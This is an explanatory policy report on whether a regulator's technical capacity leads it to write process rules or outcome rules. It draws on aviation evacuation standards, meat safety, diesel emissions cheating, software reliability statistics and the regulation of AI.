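# How a Regulator's Technical Capacity Affects Whether It Writes Process or Outcome Rules

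## Kinds of rule, and what technical capacity means

Safety regulation uses binding rules to make firms reduce the harm that their products or activities can do. Some rules require a firm to manage its risks in a stated way and keep records of doing so. Others set a result, such as a limit on emissions, and let the firm choose how to reach it. It is not obvious why a regulator ends up with one form rather than the other, but one common-sense explanation is that an agency without the technical skill to measure results will fall back on checking procedures.

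The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certification code uses two kinds of rule to help passengers get out of a burning aircraft in time. Under EASA's *CS 25.801 Ditching* and the paragraphs that follow it, the maker of an aeroplane with more than 44 passenger seats must show that a full load of passengers and crew can reach the ground within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency. This is an outcome rule, also called a performance standard, because it sets a result and leaves the method mostly to the maker. The same code also requires a "Type I" exit to be a floor-level opening at least 61 cm wide and 121.9 cm high, and one such exit on each side of the fuselage permits up to 45 passenger seats. This is a design rule, which prescribes a specific technology or action.

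The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has both of these kinds and a third, the process rule, which requires a firm to analyse risks, plan, and manage itself in a stated way. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), Part 5 of the US aviation regulations, requires airlines, charter operators and aircraft manufacturers to analyse their own systems, look for hazards, assess the risks, develop controls, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before a control goes into use. It sets no time limit or door size. An airline might list cabin bags in the aisle as a hazard and rewrite its safety briefing. It might also overlook the bags and still comply, so long as its process had the required parts. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) gave this type its scholarly name and contrasted it with the older technology-based and performance-based kinds.

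### The National Academies grid

In 2018 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a scheme for classifying these forms, after the federal pipeline safety agency asked for help choosing among them. The *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classifies rules in two ways. The first is whether a rule requires a means (do this) or an end (achieve this). The second is whether it targets one contributor to the harm, the micro level, or the harm as a whole, the macro level.

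| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve (design rule) | Show that everyone can leave a building in a set time (outcome rule) |
| **Macro** | Establish and run a safety management programme (process rule) | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards (general duty) |

Rules in the bottom right cell, such as a general duty or liability for an oil spill, specify the ultimate end and are mostly enforced after something has gone wrong. The regulator has nothing to test beforehand, so the term "outcome rule" is best kept for the top right cell.

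The kinds of rule overlap in practice. A requirement to wear protective equipment that has passed a fire test specifies both a means and an end. Coglianese (2019) added in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that if only one method can currently achieve the required end, an outcome rule gives a firm no more freedom than a design rule.

The Academies' committee objected particularly to how rules are labelled. According to the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, people often call management requirements "performance-based" although these require no particular performance. Cary Coglianese, a committee member, and Thomas Menzies, the study's director, made the same complaint in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), noting that a firm under such a rule need not show that it has reduced the risk of a major accident.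 The confusion probably arises because both types of rule offer flexibility, though of different kinds. A process rule lets a firm choose its own valves but not some other way of managing itself, and in that sense it is as prescriptive as any other rule.

It is safer to classify a rule by what a firm must show to comply than by its label. An agency that replaces its valve specifications with a requirement for management plans can call the change a move to performance-based regulation, and a researcher who counts labels will record a shift towards outcomes, even though the shift was from design to process. US agencies also have some reason to favour the label. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) notes that a presidential order directs them to specify performance objectives rather than behaviour wherever feasible.

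### Paper compliance and proxies

Even correctly classified process rules differ in how much review they require from the regulator. Under the FAA's Part 5, existing aircraft manufacturers had to submit an implementation plan for the agency's approval, while existing charter operators need only submit a declaration of compliance by 28 May 2027. Both must keep records and provide data on request.

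If FAA staff read a plan and send back a bad one, the quality of the hazard analysis matters. If an inspector only confirms that the declaration and the records exist, the duty becomes a documentation rule, the least demanding kind of process rule, which a firm meets by having the required record, whatever its quality. Which of these a firm faces usually depends on what inspectors do rather than on the regulation's wording. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) warns of the same decline in AI regulation, where compliance can become "symbolic documentation" if nobody attends to capacity. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) finds it in the Basel II bank capital rules, under which banks disclosed the statistical models they use to estimate risk to regulators who could not assess whether those models worked.

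Outcome rules have a weakness too, because a regulator that tests a product before release cannot observe the harm itself and has to test a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that harm. The 90-second evacuation is a proxy. In its standard mix of volunteers, 40 per cent are women, 15 per cent are women over 50, and none are children under 12. *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* (2020), by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, compared the test with real events, using 40 accident investigation reports on evacuations from 2008 to 2018. Only seven reports allowed any estimate of the time taken, and those times ranged from 57 seconds to about five minutes. In 12 of the 40, crew members described passengers leaving, or trying to leave, with their bags.

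A later case looks worse, though the evidence is weaker. One passenger said the evacuation after a fire on a Denver runway in July 2025 took 10 to 15 minutes, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Duckworth (2025). The FAA had not published a time.

The rules also allow manufacturers to replace the staged evacuation with calculations based on tests of doors and slides, which are even further removed from a real emergency. The auditors found that manufacturers increasingly use these calculations, sometimes with data a decade old. FAA officials point to high survival rates in accidents, which they credit to less flammable cabins and better seats. The auditors' findings don't prove that aircraft are unsafe, but they do show that an outcome rule calls for two kinds of skill: timing the evacuation, which almost anyone can do with a stopwatch, and researching whether 90 seconds with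 those volunteers predicts anything about a real fire.

### What technical capacity consists of

Technical capacity is a regulator's ability to measure and judge what it regulates. It depends on staff skill, tools, money and access to information. An agency can be strong in some of these and weak in others.

Most people take technical capacity to mean skill. A rough measure is the number of qualified engineers or statisticians per regulated firm. A better one would be whether the staff can redo a firm's analysis and find errors deliberately planted in it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* notes that in public purchasing, an institution may have technical literacy but still lack the ability to specify what it needs or to challenge a supplier's claims.

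Tools are laboratories, test equipment and software, and one way to measure them is to count the tests an agency can run without a firm's help. The FAA has a medical institute that studies seating density and exit size, and a technical centre that tests how cabin materials burn. But owning a laboratory does not guarantee good results. When the institute tested whether seat size slows evacuation, it used only able-bodied people under 60, and concluded that current seating should not impede 99 per cent of the US population. A June 2025 National Academies review, quoted in Senator Duckworth's letter, found that the research did not support this conclusion.

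Money is the easiest part of technical capacity to count. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades funding and expertise together. A policy gets the bottom grade if it mentions neither, and the top grade if it guarantees ring-fenced, long-term funding and includes plans to recruit, train and keep specialists. The scale measures only what a policy promises, so a regulator whose policy gets the top grade could still have half its posts empty.

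Access means that the relevant information reaches people who can use it. The FAA has poor access to information about evacuations. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the agency leaves the results of evacuation demonstrations with the manufacturers and collects no data on what slows real evacuations. One could measure access by the share of a firm's safety tests for which the regulator holds the underlying data, or by the number of days between a request and an answer.

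The weakest of these parts may matter more than their average, because a skilled team without data cannot judge much. Adding up scores for each part would therefore probably give a misleading measure of capacity. Any measure also has to be independent of the rules the agency writes. Inferring that a regulator is skilled because it writes outcome rules assumes the link between capacity and rule type that this report examines.

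Legal authority, which is what the law permits a regulator to demand, test or block, is separate from technical capacity. A statutory right to see test data gives a regulator authority, but it has capacity only if its analysts have the data and understand them. US aviation offers an example of each without the other. In 2018 Congress ordered the FAA to set minimum seat dimensions and review its evacuation standards within about a year, and auditors found in 2020 that missing data had hampered this work. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, knows a good deal about evacuations but can only make recommendations. It recommended that the FAA study how cabin bags affect evacuations, and the FAA agreed, but there was still no research programme at the time of the audit.

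The body that writes a rule is often not the one that enforces it, so it also matters whose capacity is measured. The National Academies point out that the "regulator" behind a command may be a legislature or even a court. In the European Union, lawmakers wrote the AI Act, but authorities in the member states must run its regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out AI systems under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) calls building those authorities' capacity "formidable" because they need technical, regulatory and fundamental-rights expertise together. When lawmakers write a rule, they may or may not try to anticipate what its enforcer will be able to do.

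Regulators also adopt rules from one another. EASA's 90-second requirement matches almost word for word the American text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.801 Ditching* (2013), and the FAA introduced its evacuation test in 1967, decades before EASA existed. The form of the European rule is therefore weak evidence of what EASA could measure when it adopted the rule.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

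The testable hypothesis is that, for a given risk, rules should shift from process to outcome as the enforcing body's technical capacity rises, because checking a result takes more skill than checking a file. The best evidence would come from one hazard under one regulator, before and after a jump in capacity, or from the same hazard in two countries whose regulators differ in little but capacity. The evidence would also need to show that capacity rose before the rule changed, because if an agency adopts an outcome rule and then hires people to enforce it, the rule has produced the capacity.

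Counting rules by date can mislead when the rules cover different risks. The FAA has required evacuation demonstrations, an outcome rule, since 1967. It first issued Part 5, a process rule, in 2015 and extended it to manufacturers in 2024. Part 5 covers every hazard in a firm's operations and did not replace the evacuation rule, yet a simple count would show the agency moving from outcome to process, which would seem to contradict the hypothesis unless its capacity fell. Regulators normally mix types of rule. Coglianese reported that they used every type in all four of the Academies' case studies, which covered pipelines and offshore oil and gas in North America and the North Sea. A test should therefore track the form of the main rule for a given risk, or the balance among the rules that address it.

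An inspector can check a design rule, such as a required door width, with a tape measure, although choosing the width took engineering knowledge. A regulator that cannot test results may therefore use design rules as well as process rules, and a fair test of how capacity affects the choice has to record both. The test will also have to rely on cases, because the National Academies found a lack of systematic research even on which types of rule work under which conditions. They advised regulators to choose a type that suits their own capacity, but that advice is not evidence that regulators do so.

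Three other explanations compete with this one. The nature of the risk may determine the form of the rule, because even a highly skilled regulator cannot measure its success at preventing catastrophes that almost never happen. Process rules may require more skill than outcome rules, because judging a firm's own risk analysis is harder than reading a test result. In that case, regulators should write more process rules as their capacity grows. Or statutes, courts and lobbying may fix the form of a rule before anyone considers what the regulator can measure.

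## The case that capacity decides the form of the rule

The best argument for the hypothesis starts from how hard it is for a regulator to get information. Coglianese and Lazer mainly asked when process rules work, but their reasoning also explains why a regulator that measures outcomes badly might be right to choose a process rule.

They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. A process rule applies at the planning stage, when a meat plant works out where bacteria could get in. A design rule applies at the acting stage, when the plant chills the meat and cleans its surfaces. An outcome rule applies to the output, which includes harms such as contamination as well as the goods the firm sells. All three kinds of rule aim to change the output, so the regulator has to choose which stage to regulate.

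### Choosing the cheapest rule that works

Coglianese and Lazer think the government should choose the rule that achieves a given goal at the lowest total cost, counting what firms spend on complying and what the government spends on research, analysis, monitoring and enforcement. If the government's costs were zero, the form of the rule would not matter, because the government could get all the information that any form requires. It could write a perfectly detailed design rule and revise it with every new technology, measure every harm exactly and charge firms for it, or read each firm's plan and see at once whether the plan would work.

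It usually costs firms less than the government to learn how to reduce a harm, because firms know their own equipment and staff. But they have little reason to spend money on the public's behalf or to tell the regulator what they know. The regulator must therefore find a way to use firms' knowledge without relying on their good intentions.

How a government should regulate depends on how much it costs the government to measure the output, or a proxy that tracks it closely, and on how alike the regulated firms are. Sometimes a good proxy makes measurement cheap. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without installing a detector. Firms are alike in this sense if they operate in similar ways and their technology stays fairly stable over time.

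Coglianese and Lazer combine these two factors in a four-quadrant diagram. Where outputs are cheap to measure and firms are alike, either an outcome rule or a design rule can work. They generally expect the outcome rule to cost less, since firms may find a cheaper method than the regulator would have picked. Where outputs are cheap to measure but firms differ, the outcome rule is the better choice because any single technology will suit some firms badly. An emissions limit, for instance, lets a paper mill and a refinery each find its own way to comply.

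A design rule makes sense when outputs are expensive to measure and firms are alike. Petrol stations are a plausible example because they store fuel in similar tanks and slow underground leaks are hard to spot. A regulator might simply require double-walled tanks. When outputs are expensive to measure but firms differ, the regulator can neither check the results nor specify the right equipment, so a process rule is the best option left.

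Food safety belongs in this last quadrant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that even in the narrow fruit juice industry, no two processors use the same ingredient source, the same technique or identical facilities. Laboratory tests for microbes take time, so perishable food sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive.

A more capable regulator can measure outputs at lower cost. If the firms it regulates differ, the lower cost leads it to switch from a process rule to an outcome rule, consistent with the hypothesis. A regulator whose firms are alike starts with a design rule instead and may never use a process rule. Industries whose firms differ a good deal are therefore the best test of the hypothesis.

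However, the difficulty of measuring an output depends on what is being measured as well as on who measures it. Coglianese and Lazer note that nobody had devised a simple laboratory test for the safe handling and storage of chemicals, so a regulator could not have obtained one by hiring more chemists. A test of the hypothesis therefore has to compare regulators that differ in capacity but face the same hazard.

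### From advice to prediction

All of this is advice from Coglianese and Lazer about which rule would work best. They state in a footnote that they assume a government motivated to make socially optimal decisions. The hypothesis is about which rules regulators actually write, and these may differ from the rules that would work best.

The advice predicts what regulators will do only if they know roughly how well they can measure, care whether a rule works, and are legally free to choose its form. The last condition did not hold in American meat regulation. The US Department of Agriculture set limits on *Salmonella* in meat, which is an outcome rule, and in 2001 a federal appeals court held that the limits exceeded the department's authority. The court objected that the limits partly measured contamination already on the raw meat when it reached the plant, not that the department lacked the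 laboratory capacity to test for it.

A weaker version of the argument does not require regulators to match rules to their capacity deliberately. They might adopt rules for various reasons and drop the ones that fail, so that the surviving rules come to fit what their enforcers can do. This process would probably be slow, and it would require failures to be visible. The argument also assumes that a regulator will drop a failing outcome rule instead of learning to measure outcomes better.

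Coglianese and Lazer offer some evidence of how regulators behave in practice. Department of Agriculture inspectors had long checked carcasses by sight and smell ("poke and sniff"), which misses microbes. In 1996 the department began to require meat and poultry plants to identify their own hazards, find where they could control them, set limits at those points and keep records. It added tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* where it could run them. The department seems to have turned to a process rule because it could not measure the harm well enough, but the case fits equally well with the idea that microbes are simply hard to regulate by results.

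Their other example compares fish inspection in Canada and the United States. Canada required processors to get their safety plans approved in advance, while the FDA checked plans only afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to money, calling the FDA "resource-starved". This claim is about real behaviour, and it shows that resources affect how a rule works. But both countries had process rules. The richer regulator used its money to enforce its rule more closely, and nothing in the comparison suggests it was moving towards an outcome rule.

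### An invented example

A small calculation shows why a regulator that cares about results might switch from one form to the other. The numbers are invented.

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 products, of which 30 will be unsafe if firms take no extra care. Making one of these safe costs the firm 4. Under an outcome rule, the regulator tests every product before sale and catches an unsafe one with probability *q*. When it catches one, it keeps the product off the market and fines the firm 20. A firm that skips the extra care expects to pay 20*q*, so it will take care only if 20*q* is more than 4, or *q* is more than 0.2.

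Under a process rule, the regulator makes firms look for hazards and does no testing itself. Suppose that for 10 of the 30 unsafe products, firms find a fix that saves them more than it costs. They fix those 10 and leave the other 20 as they are. Planning can have this kind of effect in practice. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to follow them. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

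| Chance of catching an unsafe product (*q*) | Expected fine | Do firms take care? | Unsafe products reaching the public: outcome rule | Unsafe products reaching the public: process rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | No | 27 | 20 |
| 0.19 | 3.8 | No | 24.3 | 20 |
| 0.21 | 4.2 | Yes | 0 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 12 | Yes | 0 | 20 |

A weak regulator, with *q* at 0.1, protects the public better with the process rule, while a strong one, with *q* at 0.6, does better with the outcome rule. Both have the same goal and choose sensibly, but they choose different rules because one has a better test.

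The change is also sudden. Raising the test's power from 0.1 to 0.19 keeps fewer than three additional unsafe products off the market. The next small improvement removes all the rest, because taking care then costs firms less than the expected fine. Costs vary among real firms, so the switch would be more gradual in practice, but a regulator could still spend years improving its tests before an outcome rule became worth having. A researcher looking for a steady drift from process to outcome rules might miss the effect.

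The threshold of 0.2 is the cost of care divided by the fine. If the legislature raised the fine to 50, the threshold would fall to 0.08, and the weak regulator's test would be good enough to make every firm take care. Heavy penalties, which depend on legal authority, can therefore make up for weak technical capacity. A fair comparison of two regulators has to account for the penalties each can impose.

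The example's support for the hypothesis depends heavily on the assumption that the process rule succeeds equally well under both regulators. Coglianese and Lazer would not accept this in general, since they think most process rules need a regulator that can judge how firms plan or whether they carry out their plans. The example also assumes that firms can respond to a test only by making the product safe or risking a fine, but real firms have found other responses.

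### Firms that can predict the test

In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) used real cases to show how outcome rules go wrong when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance. The clearest cases of deliberate evasion involve diesel engines, whose makers knew the test in advance.

In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited emissions from heavy truck engines. Its laboratory test ran each engine at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how manufacturers programmed their engines to meet the limit under those conditions. After an extended time on the open road, the engines switched to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides,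 and the pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

Seven diesel engine manufacturers settled in 1998, agreeing to pay $83.4 million in penalties and to spend more than $1 billion in all, according to EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement*. They contested the claim that they had installed illegal "defeat devices". Volkswagen later did much the same with its diesel cars, using software that apparently detected laboratory monitoring equipment. The cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road, and the company avoided being caught for nearly seven years.

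To add this kind of cheating to the invented example, suppose a firm can spend 1 on software that recognises the test and cuts the chance of being caught from 0.6 to 0.1. Cheating then costs 3 (1 for the software plus an expected fine of 2), which is less than the 4 it costs to make the product safe. Every firm cheats, and 27 unsafe products reach the public, as many as under the weak regulator. So to judge whether it can enforce an outcome rule, a regulator needs to estimate *q* after firms have had time to study the test.

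Coglianese and Nash recommend that regulators try to anticipate how firms will respond to a test and then keep looking for signs of evasion. An agency that tests engines therefore needs staff who understand how software might tell a laboratory test from driving on a road, as well as staff who can measure exhaust gas. It also needs to test under conditions the manufacturer cannot predict.

The skill need not be rare or expensive. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) reports that regulators discovered Volkswagen's deception only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of its cars on the road. The EPA could presumably have afforded the same test, and it had already dealt with the same deception in trucks. Its failure seems to have come more from misplaced trust in a laboratory test than from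 a lack of skill or money.

Coglianese's cases support the advice that a regulator unable to check outcomes should be wary of outcome rules. They give less support to the prediction that such a regulator will avoid them, since some write outcome rules anyway. New Zealand's outcome-based building regulation, for example, contributed to a crisis involving up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings. If capacity does decide the form of a rule, it may do so through the regulator's own estimate of its capacity, which can be wrong.

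Outcome rules can also fail without any cheating. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes how the United States first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average adult man, and manufacturers designed air bags that passed. Those air bags put children and smaller adults at risk, and some died in otherwise minor accidents. Another standard required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them and left the lids off, which increased the risk of poisoning.

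In both cases, regulators kept the outcome rule and improved the test. They added dummies of different sizes and required containers that adults could open and children could not. The rule came before the ability to measure well, the reverse of the order the hypothesis predicts.

### What to expect for banks, devices and AI

For banks, the capacity view predicts that the form of a rule will depend on the statistical skill of the supervisor, the public body that continuously examines banks. A supervisor can eventually compare a bank's estimated losses with its actual losses if it has the necessary data and staff who can tell a bad model from bad luck. The view predicts that supervisors with both will set accuracy standards, while others will ask banks to document and review their models. The difference should be clearest between supervisors that oversee similar banks using the same kind of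 model.

Medical software often does one narrow task, which makes its results easier to check. If a program looks for tumours in scans, a regulator can run it on scans that doctors have already diagnosed and count the tumours it misses. A regulator with clinicians, statisticians and a private collection of such scans should write outcome rules for this software. The collection has to be private because a developer could otherwise tune its program to the test. A regulator without these resources should write process rules that cover how the developer designs and checks the product.

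AI regulators are mostly new, and AI systems differ widely and change quickly, so the capacity view predicts that regulators will start with process rules. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend such rules for AI in general, arguing that its harmful outputs are often too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. They make an exception for narrow tools such as AI-assisted car brakes, which can be tested in the same way as any other brakes. In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), they explain that foundation models are harder to regulate because people can adapt them to many tasks, each with its own risks.

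Much of that argument concerns the technology itself and would hold for a well-staffed regulator too. The capacity view is that process rules for AI also result partly from regulators' inexperience. If so, outcome rules should appear early where measuring takes little skill, such as comparing how often a hiring program selects men and women. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, outcome rules should appear as public bodies acquire expert staff, access to the models and evaluations that developers cannot easily game. If a public body can already test for a particular danger but the law still requires only a plan from developers to manage it, something other than capacity is deciding the form of the rule.

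## The case that the nature of the risk decides

In the invented example, an outcome rule protected the public once the regulator's test caught more than a fifth of unsafe products, and better staff or equipment could bring the test to that level. A rival view is that no regulator can reach that level for some harms, because the failures are too rare or the products too varied for any test it could finish before it has to decide. An expert agency would then write process rules for those harms just as a weak one would, and readers could infer little about its skill from the form of its rules.

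### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, independently of other uses. The chance that it survives *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a regulator needs to see *n* uses without a failure, where *n* is large enough that a product failing at rate *p* would have only a 5 per cent chance of that record. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, this is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

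Showing that a product fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 uses without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. Such a test is feasible if each use is short. But showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Aviation regulators use the billion-hour figure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on aircraft systems, sets a tolerable frequency for failures at each level of severity. The table applies the 3/*p* rule to the three most serious categories.

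| Severity of failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running nonstop | 1,000 copies running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major (for example, physical distress to passengers) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous (for example, a few deaths or serious injuries) | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic (multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft) | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

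In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defended the strictest target. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the target still has about a 1 in 10 chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

They also reached the same obstacle with a different statistical method. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some number of hours without failing should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. An even chance of a billion more hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. A regulator that will pay for only 1,000 hours of testing, but wants to expect a million hours without failure, more or less has to believe the program can achieve that before the test begins.

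### Shortcuts that work for hardware

Engineers do not usually test hardware for billions of hours either. They measure how often each part fails, which takes a feasible amount of time, and add a backup. If two parts fail independently, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours on average.

But two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. One remedy is to have separate teams write different versions and use the output that most versions agree on. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers three versions that each fail on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail on about 3 inputs in a trillion.

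But the failures probably aren't independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason: some inputs are hard, so an input that makes one team's version fail is more likely to make another's fail. A regulator could try to measure how often versions fail together, but if the rate has to be less than once in a billion hours, the regulator would again need billions of hours of testing.

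Another idea is to keep fixing bugs, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs and a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The search would take so long because the easy bugs turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

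Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish very low failure rates for software. Society could accept a less demanding target or stop trying to prove reliability by experiment, but they found neither option very appealing. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed for confirming ultra-high reliability in systems that depend on complex software, and that better statistics would not help much because there was too little evidence to analyze. Even a developer that met the target would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

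### What aviation regulators require of software

The FAA has certified aircraft systems for decades, so its software rules should be a good test of whether technical skill leads regulators to write outcome rules. The agency does have a numerical target, and for hardware a manufacturer can support its case with failure rates and calculations, although the FAA also wants engineering judgement. For complex, software-based systems, however, the agency relies on "development assurance", evidence that the developer specified, built and checked the system in a disciplined way.

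The main standard for this is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide from a company that sells development tools, describes the standard's aim as a level of confidence proportionate to the software's effect on safety. The standard has five levels, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software with no effect on safety.

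At the higher levels, a developer has to plan the work, write detailed requirements, and link each one to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. The links should expose requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Level A also sets a demanding standard for testing the program's logic. Suppose the software may deploy the thrust reversers only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. The developer has to test it with both conditions true, then with each one false in turn, to show that either condition can block deployment by itself.

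These tests have right and wrong answers, so DO-178C requires more than paperwork. But the developer never has to use the results to show that the failure rate is below one in a billion. Judged by what a firm must show to comply, DO-178C is a process rule that sits under an outcome target.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage explaining that the standard's writers offered no guidance on methods for predicting software reliability because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini quote a similar explanation from an earlier edition. This is better evidence for the risk view than the form of the rule alone, because it gives the writers' motive, which was unrelated to a shortage of staff.

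The case has some limits. DO-178C is not strictly compulsory. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable way to comply, and a developer may propose another. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) takes the same position, provided the alternative is equally safe. The two agencies also should not count as independent evidence, because they accept the same jointly published standard.

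A good process also may not prove that a product is reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all *n* attempts. For someone with no prior opinion of the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so after ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. They criticized the aviation approach for requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, certifying by "some other, insufficient method". The nature of the risk can explain why the FAA has no outcome test for software, but it does not show that the process rule is an adequate substitute.

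### Near misses as a proxy

Where catastrophes are too rare to count, a regulator might count something more common that tends to precede them. For an offshore oil platform, this could be gas leaks, small fires or brief losses of control over a well. A rule could then limit the number of leaks a year, and an inspector could check the count.

In their study of pipelines and offshore drilling, the National Academies warned that data on near misses and other precursors may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to support an enforceable outcome rule. A platform could halve its small leaks and be no less likely to explode, if explosions come from an unusual combination of faults. The Academies still thought the data useful for watching trends and for helping firms judge their own safety programmes.

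Norway's offshore safety regulator has gone further than most by combining its safety data into a single indicator of major accident risk. According to the indicator, the risk fell by about half in a decade. But the National Academies noted that major accidents were too infrequent for anyone to verify the estimate, and it was unclear how much of any improvement came from the regulator's process rules. An agency can reasonably use such an indicator to help decide where to send inspectors, but fining a company because its score went up would be much harder to defend.

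Enforcement could also make the data less reliable. The US offshore regulator set up a voluntary, confidential system for reporting near misses. If firms were penalized for a high count, they would have good reason to report fewer of them.

The same lack of data makes it hard to tell whether process rules prevent catastrophes. The committee knew of only one study that could support a causal link between a process rule and better results. Lori Bennear compared more than 30,000 US factories and estimated that those in states with pollution-planning rules cut their toxic emissions by about 30 per cent relative to the others. The improvement was no longer statistically significant after six years. She could measure the effect because factories emit pollution all the time.

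### Variety and change in AI

Coglianese and Crum make a different argument about AI, which doesn't depend on failures being rare. A regulator writes one standard for a whole class of products and assumes that they are fairly stable and cause a known set of problems for reasons that somebody understands. Coglianese and Crum think AI breaks these assumptions because developers build systems in many different ways, people use them for very different purposes, and both the systems and the uses keep changing.

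Their examples of harm show how little one test would cover. A self-driving car in Arizona detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her but failed to classify her as a pedestrian. Social media algorithms recommended material about suicide to a 14-year-old who later killed herself. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to favour men from historical data with far more male applicants. A braking test, a content test and a comparison of selection rates would each catch only one of these problems. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have listed more than 1,000 risks associated with AI.

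They think design rules do no better. A system that is banned from using race as a variable can still learn to discriminate through postcodes. Under the process rules they favour, firms would test for harms before and after release, and regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records.

Their exception for narrow tools such as car brakes makes sense because a braking test measures how the car stops, whatever made the decision to brake. Although they object to uniform performance tests for AI as a whole, they would also accept some specific requirements for the outputs of general-purpose systems. A regulator might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves.

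The variety of a system's uses is a weaker obstacle than rarity, because a regulator with more staff could test a general-purpose system on several hundred uses instead of ten. Greater capacity would therefore reduce part of the problem Coglianese and Crum describe. Change may be harder to overcome. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failures. If an AI developer updates its model every few weeks, a regulator may never finish that run, even setting aside the problems specific to AI evaluations.

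### Making an outcome testable

Supporters of the capacity view can reply that whether an outcome is testable depends partly on who is trying to test it. The FAA once assessed aircraft systems by asking whether a single fault could bring down the aircraft. In 1982, as systems grew more complex, it began to assign probabilities to failures. A skilled regulator can invent a way to measure a risk, and the risk then looks as if it had always been measurable.

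Sometimes the regulator can make a requirement testable by asking less of the product. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for British nuclear power stations barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get the rest from separate safety equipment. By the 3/*p* rule, the claim about the software can be supported with about 30,000 simulated emergencies, which is a practical number to run. Some of the difficulty remains, because the designer still has to argue that the software and the separate equipment won't fail together.

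Testers can also easily run some systems faster than they would run in normal use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, a test could reach the expected time of the first failure in 16 days, even at their very strict target. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so this method doesn't help with them.

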